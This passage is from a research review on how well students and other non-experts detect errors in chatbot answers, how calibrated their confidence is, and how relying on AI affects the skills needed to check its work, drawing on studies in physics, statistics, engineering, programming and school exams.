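| Puppart and Aru | 36 final-year school students | 48% | 28.5% | 0.5 |
| Abdelghani and colleagues | 63 pupils aged 14–15 | 29% | 24% | 0.07 |

All three groups rejected between a fifth and a third of the good answers. They differed much more in how many bad answers they rejected, so greater caution cannot explain why the engineering students caught so many errors.

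### Being told to look for errors

The engineering students knew that their task was to decide whether solutions were correct. Puppart and Aru hid their study's real purpose from the Estonian students, who believed it was about motivation. They asked the students to solve as many puzzles as possible and offered each ChatGPT solution as help that the students could use or decline. This is closer to ordinary use, in which nobody tells users that an answer might be a test.

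Instructions can make people very cautious. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) had 20 trainee physics teachers in Uruguay write down how they would check a classmate's solution, then attempt a problem about the electric field of a charged rod before asking a chatbot to solve it. All 20 chatbot solutions were correct, but no student accepted one as valid after a first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting the solution but wanted to check something, and four did not accept it. Earlier physics studies had raised the opposite concern, that students accept wrong ChatGPT answers or mistake good writing for good science.

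If the solutions had been wrong, the same caution would have looked like a perfect detection rate. Eight of the students had solved the problem at least partly and could check signs, units and the logic of the procedure. The other twelve had not reached a consistent result and had trouble following the chatbot's mathematics. One said they could not accept the solution because they could not follow the integration and so could not tell whether it was correct. That is an honest and sensible response, but it reflects what the student knows and would be the same whether the integration was right or wrong.

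Even students who know that an answer contains errors may not find them. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, gave 30 students in a power engineering course at Georgia Tech a solution by ChatGPT's o1 model that contained three errors, and asked them to find, explain and correct them. Most students missed at least one error, and about a quarter found none. In 2023, when the course used solutions by the older GPT-4, most students identified the errors.

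The main error in o1's solution was its strategy. Some electrical equipment draws *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the supply and the equipment without doing useful work. The students had to choose components that would cancel as much of it as possible while the equipment's demand varied between −36 and 60 units. The solution cancelled it exactly at the two extremes, which left up to 48 units uncancelled in between. Cancelling it exactly at −12 and 36 would have left at most 24 anywhere in the range. Most of the calculations were correct for the chosen strategy, so a student who checked only the arithmetic would have found little wrong. The solution also included the false claim that no better result was possible with those components.

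One student reportedly worked through a problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then did not know how to continue. Working independently is normally the best check available, but it fails when the person and the chatbot make the same mistake, and the person then becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

### Knowledge and effort

Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of the difference between the statistics learners and the engineering students. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of research on AI in programming courses, warns that fluent output can be most persuasive to learners with the least independent knowledge to challenge it. It cites a study by Prather and colleagues in which stronger novices could ignore a system's poor suggestions, but struggling students were led further off course by them. If this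 is typical, a chatbot that makes mistakes will widen the gap between strong and weak students even when both get the same answers.

Among the French pupils, those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly worse at telling good explanations from poor ones. They may have overestimated their knowledge, or read the answers less carefully because the topic felt familiar.

Checking an answer also takes more effort than accepting it. The Estonian students who spent longer deciding about wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a rank correlation of −0.41), but those who spent longer on right solutions also rejected more of them (0.35). Students who deliberate may therefore be more suspicious without being better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They may also have taken longer because they were already suspicious.

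### Noticing, reporting and judging fitness

Some studies of ordinary coursework record only what students choose to report. In *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026), 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept journals of their work with AI tools. The journals cover 962 exchanges, each with the student's prompt, the AI system's response and the student's assessment. Students rated 82.2% of the responses as perfect, 17.3% as having minor flaws and 0.5% as having major errors.

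Nobody independently checked the responses, so these figures do not show what share of errors the students caught. The 82.2% could mean that the systems were usually right or that the students usually missed their errors. The form also gave students a reason to overlook small problems, because reporting a flaw meant having to describe what they did about it, while choosing "perfect" let them move on. The course required the journals but did not grade them, so students earned no marks for being more honest.

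The students described 172 interventions. In 74.4% of them, they objected that the chatbot's response did not suit the task, for instance because it was too generic, too complicated or outside the project's scope. One student who was designing a workflow for a medical device found the response too general and supplied more details about the device. Only 29 interventions (16.9%) concerned a mistake of fact, logic or format. Where the journals showed what a student did, the student usually edited the output (51%) or changed the prompt (28.2%). Students rejected a response outright in only 11 cases.

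Students can judge whether an answer suits their project because they know the project, but judging whether it is true requires knowledge of the subject, which they are still acquiring. The course emphasised design and requirements over programming, which probably increased the share of objections about suitability. Still, a company that saw such journals could easily conclude that its users were actively overseeing the system, when they had hardly checked whether its statements were correct.

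### When most answers are right

Half of the solutions in Deutsch and Oca's survey were wrong. In most ordinary use, the *base rate of errors*, the share of the system's answers that are wrong, is much lower, which makes a rejected answer more likely to be correct.

If 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong, and the engineering students rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the survey, they would reject 46 of the 50 wrong answers and about 200 (21%) of the 950 right ones. Only 46 of their 246 rejections, about 19%, would be correct, compared with 81% in the survey. The students would still catch the same share of wrong answers, but there would be far more right answers for them to reject by mistake.

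If 5% of the answers were wrong, the students would also do worse than someone who accepted every answer. The *deference baseline* is the accuracy a judge would get by always accepting the model's answer. In the survey it was 50%, and the students beat it with 86% of their judgments correct. With 5% errors, the baseline would be 95%, and the students would judge only about 80% of the answers correctly. If they kept rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would beat the baseline only when more than about one answer in five was wrong.

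Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but one is often worse than the other. A student who rejects a right answer may lose a few minutes looking it up, while one who accepts a wrong answer may learn something false. If the students looked up only the answers they rejected, they would check 246 answers instead of 1,000 and still find 46 of the 50 errors, provided they had a reliable source and knew how to use it.

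If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a group that catches only 15% of errors would let through 42.5 of them. That is 4.25 errors per 100 answers, compared with 5 before checking, so the accepted answers would be about as unreliable as the original set.

Even a careful, fairly perceptive judge can have a low detection rate when errors are rare. Suppose a judge is as sensitive as the engineering students, knows that 5% of answers are wrong, and wants only to make as few mistakes as possible. In theory, this judge should raise the threshold from 0.80 to about 2.4. The judge would then catch only about 41% of the errors but would reject fewer than 1% of the right answers. Overall accuracy would be 96.4%, only 1.4 percentage points higher than if the judge accepted every answer.

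To judge when to doubt an answer, a learner would have to know how often the chatbot is wrong, and few do. Learners who expect few errors have little reason to look for them. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 79% of 52 physics students agreed, before any lesson on the subject, that language models can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 54% believed that the models can accurately check a student's work for mistakes.

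Measured chatbot error rates vary widely. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor called LearnLM. The tutors found factual errors in 5 of its 3,617 draft messages, or 0.1%. One of the five gave the wrong number in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor corrected it. If the engineering students had checked these messages and been as likely to reject sound ones, they would have rejected about 760 sound messages while looking for the five errors.

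Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of conceptual physics questions, 100 times each. It got 24% of the attempts wrong in mechanics and 43% in electricity and magnetism. On two mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who checked the answer by asking again would have been falsely reassured.

A chatbot's error rate can also depend on who is asking. In the Munich statistics exam, Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 7% of 2,389 pieces of feedback. The rate was 2.6% when the student had answered the question correctly and 11% when the student had not. The students who most needed the feedback, and were probably least able to check it, were thus about four times as likely to receive a faulty explanation. The French pupils' own prompts produced good explanations only 38.9% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the researchers' well-formulated prompts.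 Pupils who could not ask a precise question therefore had more poor answers to detect.

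## Do learners know when they might be wrong?

Scalable oversight also assumes that judges know when to doubt an answer, so that they can pass it to a teacher or an expert. One of the trainee physics teachers in Uruguay doubted a solution they could not follow and refused to accept it. A student who understands just as little but feels sure will accept it without asking anyone. Chatbot users are often only slightly less confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

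### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches their actual accuracy, which shows whether they are overconfident or underconfident. *Resolution* is whether the judge is more confident when right than when wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction but calls resolution "metacognitive sensitivity".

Suppose a student is 90% confident in every judgment and is right 70% of the time. She is poorly calibrated, because she is right less often than she thinks. She also has no resolution, because her confidence never changes. If she said 70% every time, she would be perfectly calibrated but still unable to say which of her judgments someone should check.

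The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right judgment and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The student's score is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

Someone who always says 50% also scores 0.25, because the difference is always 0.5. The student is right 70% of the time, but by this measure her stated confidence is no more informative than saying 50% every time.

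If she said 70% every time, she would score 0.21. Her overconfidence adds 0.04, the square of the gap between 90% and 70%. Suppose a classmate is also right 70% of the time, but he is 90% confident in half of his judgments and right on 90% of them, and 50% confident in the other half and right on 50% of them. He scores 0.17, which is 0.04 better than saying 70% every time, because of his resolution. He also knows which half of his judgments to have checked.

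Researchers often measure resolution with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence does not help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

### Three different beliefs

A student who reads a chatbot's explanation of a regression may believe that the explanation is right, that she would have noticed an error, and that she now understands regression. She can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, the explanation may be right even though she learned nothing from it, or she may learn a lot from a chatbot whose errors she could not spot.

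Studies of overconfidence often combine three beliefs that affect oversight differently. A student's confidence in a particular answer affects whether she passes it on, and her confidence in her ability to spot errors affects whether she looks for any. If she wrongly believes she has learned the subject, she may stop studying and then judge later answers with less knowledge than she thinks she has.

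### Confidence that the answer is right

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, a kind of confidence that users normally do not see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this confidence with how confident people were in the model's answers when they read its explanations. They recruited 301 people in the United States for two main experiments. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, many of them too hard for people without training in the subject. GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

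In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' normal explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right, with an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 for each model. The models' own confidence was a better guide, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. It therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but readers got little of that information from the explanations.

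The researchers chose questions across the full range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. This partly explains why people seemed so overconfident. A user who always says 90% is overconfident by 40 percentage points if the chatbot is right half the time, but perfectly calibrated if it is right 90% of the time. A more accurate chatbot can therefore improve users' calibration without making them better at judging answers. The user who always says 90% would still have zero resolution, because they couldn't tell which 10% of the answers were wrong.

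In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses, with a median of nine words across the models, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest responses). A student who asks a chatbot for more detail may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

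People responded sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure" and "I am sure". To simulate a chatbot that expresses its confidence more accurately, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's actual confidence. In those ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, they did not choose the right answer more often. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, people were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A non-expert who doubts an answer does not necessarily know a better one, and so needs someone to pass the question to.

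### Overestimating scores with and without AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once for each problem, and were asked afterward how many they had got right. On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. They also thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right by itself, whereas it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They may have overestimated their scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT, since 59% of them described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

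A second study, with 452 people, included a group without AI and offered participants money for estimating their scores accurately. The group with ChatGPT got 13.3 problems right and estimated 17.1. The group without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems despite the incentive, so this comparison is not evidence that AI made people overconfident.

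The clearest difference between people with and without AI was in who overestimated their performance. Without AI, weaker performers knew less about how well they had done and overestimated it more, which is called the *Dunning-Kruger effect*. Using a statistical model, the researchers did not find this link between skill and self-knowledge among people using ChatGPT. The lowest-scoring quarter still overestimated by more than the highest-scoring quarter, but in the model, a general tendency to overestimate could account for this. A person's score is also a weaker measure of their own skill when most of the answers come from the same chatbot. An overseer therefore can't assume that only the weakest judges are overconfident.

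Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second study, those using ChatGPT reported an average confidence of 86 in their right answers and 83 in their wrong ones, compared with 78 and 73 for those without it. Confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right in both groups, with an AUC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it. Similarly, the engineering students Deutsch and Oca surveyed mostly reported high confidence whether or not they had judged a solution correctly.

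Another experiment also found no clear effect of AI on resolution. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 British adults practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without AI. The groups did not differ significantly in how well people's confidence separated their right test answers from their wrong ones.

| Confidence in | AUC |
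|---|---|
| A model's answers, as rated by people (Steyvers and colleagues) | 0.59–0.60 |
| A model's answers, from its own probabilities (Steyvers and colleagues) | 0.75–0.78 |
| Own answers to logic problems, with ChatGPT (Fernandes and colleagues) | 0.62 |
| Own answers to logic problems, without AI (Fernandes and colleagues) | 0.61 |

### Confidence in spotting errors

There is less evidence on whether people know how well they can spot errors. A direct test would compare the share of a chatbot's errors that learners expect to catch with the share they do catch. Deutsch and Oca came closest by asking students how confident they were that they could detect AI errors. More confident students judged slightly fewer solutions correctly (a rank correlation of −0.30), but with only 38 students this could easily be chance.

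To see whether knowing a subject helps people spot errors in it, Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each subject. For GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to get more than half right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 29 percentage points in both groups, so people who considered themselves knowledgeable were about as likely to be misled as the others. Real expertise may still help, since few participants had any and the researchers relied on participants' own estimates of what they knew.

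People who said they knew more about AI were no better at judging their own answers either. Fernandes and colleagues gave ChatGPT users a questionnaire about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Those who considered themselves better at critical appraisal were more confident in their answers but did not get significantly more of them right.

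With a correlation of 0.2, technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Some people may also rate themselves highly on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their test scores. The result therefore doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, but it is a good reason not to select overseers by asking them how well they understand AI.

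### Confidence in having learned

Students can also misjudge how much they have learned from correct answers. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of learning support in an algorithms course. Generative AI raised students' confidence in their learning more than one of the other two did, but the students who used it did worst on the quiz. Maier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students did worse on an exam after practising with unrestricted ChatGPT and did not notice.

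*Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of one university statistics course, found that students with an unrestricted chatbot tended to underestimate their performance, while students without one tended to overestimate it. Students who received guidance in using the chatbot estimated their performance most accurately, although the researchers treat these results as exploratory. In Maier and colleagues' larger experiment, people predicted their score on the fractions test before taking it, and the gap between predicted and actual scores did not differ significantly between the groups. People who were more confident of managing without AI also did better on the test, so their confidence was some guide to their ability.

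*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people who use AI can judge how it affects their learning. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without access to AI, took a test without it about a week later, and then estimated how much AI had helped or would have helped their score. Students allowed to use AI estimated a gain of 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured gain of 5.1, while those not allowed to use it expected a gain of 25.2 points. The groups of students who gained most also tended to believe that AI helped most, which suggests that the estimates weren't just lucky guesses.

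Both groups thought they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, while the actual average was 51%. The students judged the effect of AI much more accurately than their own scores. Some of the gap may come from lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. If each question had four options, a student who knew 37% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 53% right on average.

A similar pattern appears in Fernandes and colleagues' first study. Participants thought they had solved 16.5 problems with ChatGPT and would have solved 11.6 without it, a gain of 4.9. On average, they actually solved 3.5 more than a large earlier sample who had worked on the same problems without AI. They overestimated the gain, but by much less than they overestimated their total score.

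However, using AI does not always correct people's beliefs about it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A student who knows that AI raised their score by five points may still not know which of its statements were false. Contractor and Reyes's result is therefore encouraging about students' ability to decide whether AI helps them learn, but we can infer little from it about their ability to decide which answers to accept.

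### Passing on doubtful answers

Suppose a well-calibrated novice reads 100 chatbot answers and estimates how likely each is to be right. The novice can accept an answer or pass it to an expert, who always judges correctly.

| Novice's confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If the novice accepts all 100 answers, 24 wrong ones get through. If the novice passes every answer below 60% confidence to an expert, the expert checks 20 answers and 14 errors remain among the other 80. With a cutoff of 80%, the expert checks 50 answers and 5 errors remain.

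The best threshold depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as having the expert check one, and count each check as a loss of 1. If the novice believes an answer is right with probability *p*, accepting it has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − *p*), so passing it on is better when *p* is below 80%. With this threshold, the total loss is 75, with 50 from the checks and 25 from the remaining errors, compared with 120 for accepting every answer and 100 for sending every answer to the expert. A student without an expert could use the same rule to decide when to open a textbook, ask a teacher or leave a question unanswered.

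If the novice were overconfident and said 99%, 95% and 85% instead of 90%, 70% and 50%, every answer would be above the 80% threshold and none would go to the expert. A supervisor could correct this by checking a sample of the answers, finding that the novice is right only 70% of the time when 95% confident, and raising the threshold to 97%. Poor resolution is a more serious problem than poor calibration, because if the novice had the same confidence in every answer, no threshold could separate the doubtful answers from the rest.

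In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, people's confidence had an AUC of about 0.6, so using it to choose which answers to pass on would be only slightly better than choosing at random. If half of 100 answers are wrong and confidence follows bell curves, the 20 answers people trust least would include about 12 or 13 wrong ones, compared with 10 in a random selection. The 20 answers in which the model has least confidence, with an AUC of 0.75, would include about 16. A chatbot that showed its confidence could help novices decide what to pass on, although *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the quality of these confidence estimates varies between models and subjects, and that training on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated.

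## Does relying on a chatbot weaken the skills that checking needs?

Judges need their own knowledge to check an answer, so oversight depends on how well they perform without AI. The work they produce with a chatbot is poor evidence of that, because it is often better than what they could have produced alone.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths problems with a plain version of GPT-4, much like ChatGPT, and others practised without AI. The pupils with GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the others on the practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI.

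A third group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but about the same in the exam. The hints removed most of the harm. Still, a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought this group had learned far more than the others.

The 17% gap is an example of *learning loss*, meaning that people who practised with AI perform worse unaided than comparable people who did not. The pupils may have missed practice that the others got, so the gap does not mean that they forgot anything.

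### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

The Turkish pupils took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so their results don't show what happens over a school year. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. These pupils chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot and which one, such as Doubao or DeepSeek. The share using one rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025.

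The researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design. For pupils who started using AI in a given month, they calculated how much scores had changed since the month before. They then subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who never used AI. For example, if new users' scores fell by 12 marks while non-users' scores fell by 2 because the exams got harder, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of 10 marks. The method assumes that, without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount. The two groups had almost identical scores and trends before the users started, which makes this assumption more plausible.

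Strömberg and colleagues found that between six and ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. These effects are percentages of the baseline mean, the average score across all the months before pupils started using AI. If that mean were 70 marks out of 100, exam scores would have fallen by 14 marks. The average time spent on a homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

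Exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 8th percentile. The effect looks larger than it would in a single subject because each pupil's marks are averaged over seven to nine subjects. Averaging evens out good and bad results, so pupils' scores differ less and the same fall equals more standard deviations. In maths alone, scores fell by 22% of the baseline mean, or 0.84 standard deviations.

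The loss took longer to appear in entrance exam scores. Pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high school entrance exam. Across all AI users, including recent ones, the loss was only about 7%. These exams cover several years of material, and recent users had learned most of it without AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the monthly exams because the researchers could not follow the same pupils through a series of entrance exams.

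The starting dates came from a survey that asked pupils when they had first used AI. Teachers told them to look up their registration dates, but the researchers could not check whether they did. If many pupils had given a date that was too late, scores would have started falling before that date, but they did not. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to develop more slowly but would not change its eventual size.

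A more serious possibility is that some pupils lost interest in school, stopped studying and started using AI at about the same time, so their scores would have fallen even without AI. However, only five pupils in the whole sample had exam scores that fell by more than 20% of the baseline mean over six months in which they didn't use AI. Most pupils had not yet started using AI in 2022 and 2023, so if such large falls were common without it, many more should have occurred among non-users.

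The loss was also larger among heavier users, at 5% for pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who reported five hours or more. Other differences between heavy and light users could explain this pattern, but so could a harmful effect of AI.

The size of the loss is harder to explain. The time saved on homework was only 5% or 6% of pupils' weekly study time, while exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils learn more from an hour of homework than from an hour of other study, and that they probably also used AI for smaller tasks during the week. Both explanations are plausible, but the homework records cannot confirm either.

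### A tutor built into university courses

Random assignment deals with the problem of pupils who start using AI because they have lost interest. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that University of Maryland researchers ran with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. The researchers randomly chose which instructors' classes would get an AI tutor, which ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected.

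Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in sections of the same course without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The estimated drop was larger for students who were the first in their families to attend university.

Unlike in Turkey and China, AI did not improve homework scores. The larger change was in participation on the course website (discussion posts, assignment submissions and quizzes), which fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students who used the tutor were also more likely to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. The tutor may therefore have replaced activities that taught students more than it did.

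Final grades measure unaided ability less directly than a closed-book exam does. If a course gives marks for participation, students who participate less can get a lower grade without knowing less. The number of students also makes the trial look more precise than it was, because whole classes received the tutor together. The comparison therefore depends on 30 instructors, and a few unusually strict ones could affect it. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots. If so, the trial measured the effect of adding a course tutor, not the effect of using AI at all.

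### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes, under supervision, to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which groups could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterward, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About three quarters of this gain remained a week later.

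Access to AI hardly improved the essays that students wrote with it. But when all the students wrote another essay without AI a week later, those who had had access wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. Only 68% of the students with access used it, so the gain among actual users may have been larger.

The students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. This may explain why the result differs from the one in Turkey, where GPT-4 could solve the problems meant to prepare pupils for the exam. In this experiment, AI did some of the writing, while the test covered facts and concepts that students could learn by reading. The students also knew that their pay depended on how well they did, which gave them a reason to learn the material.

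The experiment covered one short session at one college, and the first test had only five questions. Some students with access to AI broke the rules during that test, although Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. The gain may not last much longer than a week. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

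*Meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many studies, often report large benefits. Fan cites one by Deng and colleagues that found an average gain of 0.7 standard deviations from using ChatGPT, and one by Strohmaier and colleagues that found a gain of 0.42 in mathematics education. Both reported gains are larger than the one Contractor and Reyes measured. But Deng and colleagues' figure is for performance, which may not last once students lose access to ChatGPT. Strohmaier and colleagues found signs of substantial publication bias, which arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies by Liang and colleagues, in which only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power.

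In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. The average gain from AI was 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The effect depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam, with an estimate of 0.76 standard deviations when they could and −0.06 when they could not.

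An exam with AI measures what the student and the chatbot can do together. That is useful to an employer whose staff will use chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the student could notice that the chatbot was wrong. The estimate for exams without AI is too uncertain to show whether students lose or gain, because its 95% confidence interval (−0.36 to 0.24) includes both a moderate loss and a moderate gain.

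Only three studies allowed AI in the exam, so the evidence for a difference between exams with and without AI is also limited. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), another meta-analysis, found no significant differences between measurement tools. However, studies that use the same kind of test can still differ in whether students have AI while taking it.

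### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Many researchers reconcile these results by looking at how students use the chatbot. In their view, students who have it do their work miss the practice that learning requires, while those who ask it to explain things get something like a private tutor.

Homework times in China support the idea that pupils who rely on chatbots miss practice. Pupils who didn't use AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment, while 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months finished in under 50 minutes. These faster pupils got high homework scores, in line with the accuracy of chatbots on similar problems, but did badly in exams. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes had similar exam scores to non-users who spent the same time.

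Rismanchian and colleagues, cited by Fan, found a similar pattern in 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems it could easily solve. Their scores then fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones.

Contractor and Reyes read their students' ChatGPT conversations and classed 49% of AI users as working with AI, mainly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having AI do the work. Those who asked for explanations still had their test gains a week later. Those who had ChatGPT draft their essays produced better ones at first, but the improvement disappeared when they had to write without it. This is a milder outcome than that of the Turkish pupils, who ended up behind people who never had AI.

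In all these studies, students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The Chinese pupils who rushed their homework started with exam scores similar to other AI users', but they may have had less supervision at home or known less about how to learn with AI.

Researchers can randomly assign a tool, but they have not randomly assigned how much of the thinking a learner does. The tool doesn't settle this, because, as Fan points out, someone can read hints passively or check a complete solution carefully. The strongest evidence therefore comes from Bastani and colleagues, who compared two versions of the same model and found that the one that gave hints did much less harm. This shows that the tool's design matters, but it is only indirect evidence that the pupils' own effort explains the difference.

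There is also experimental evidence that people can learn from explanations written by a chatbot. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received ChatGPT's help with maths problems had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Receiving no help is a weak comparison, because most students can at least consult a textbook or a teacher.

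The Maryland trial fits this account less well. Grades fell even though the tutor drew on the instructor's own materials and instructors could set it to tutor students rather than instruct them directly. A good explanation may not help much if students then skip the quiz or discussion where they would have used it. The Chinese pupils who spent as long on homework as non-users also learned only about as much. The evidence that having a chatbot do the work causes harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that asking it for explanations improves on learning without AI.

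### Finding faults in code

Exam scores are only indirect evidence about oversight. A pupil who has learned less geography will probably miss more errors in a chatbot's geography answers, but none of these exams tested that. Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closer in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by testing whether programmers could find faults in code.

In one experiment, 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used before. A library is a collection of ready-made code, and Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as counting the seconds while other functions run. Half of the participants had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

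The group with AI scored about 50% on average and the group without it about 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison between question types in advance and treat it as exploratory. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, and this extra practice plausibly explains why the gap was largest on debugging.

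AI also did not make the participants significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. One participant spent up to six minutes on a single question. Everyone with AI finished the second task within the time limit, while 4 of the 26 people without it did not.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant.

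| How participants used AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
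| Repeatedly had AI find faults or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The people who left the checking to AI had the lowest scores and took the longest. Using a second AI system as a safeguard to check the first one's work could deprive people of the practice they need to check the work themselves.

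The groups are far too small for the exact scores to mean much. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who relied on it to find faults may have struggled from the start. The highest score comes from only two people, who started much like those who had AI write everything, but then asked about the code they had received.

The quiz also tested programmers on a library they had only just started using. The results therefore show that some of them failed to acquire a skill, but not that they became worse at checking code they already understood. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents than in this experiment, because agents do more of the work without questions from the user.

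### Giving up sooner

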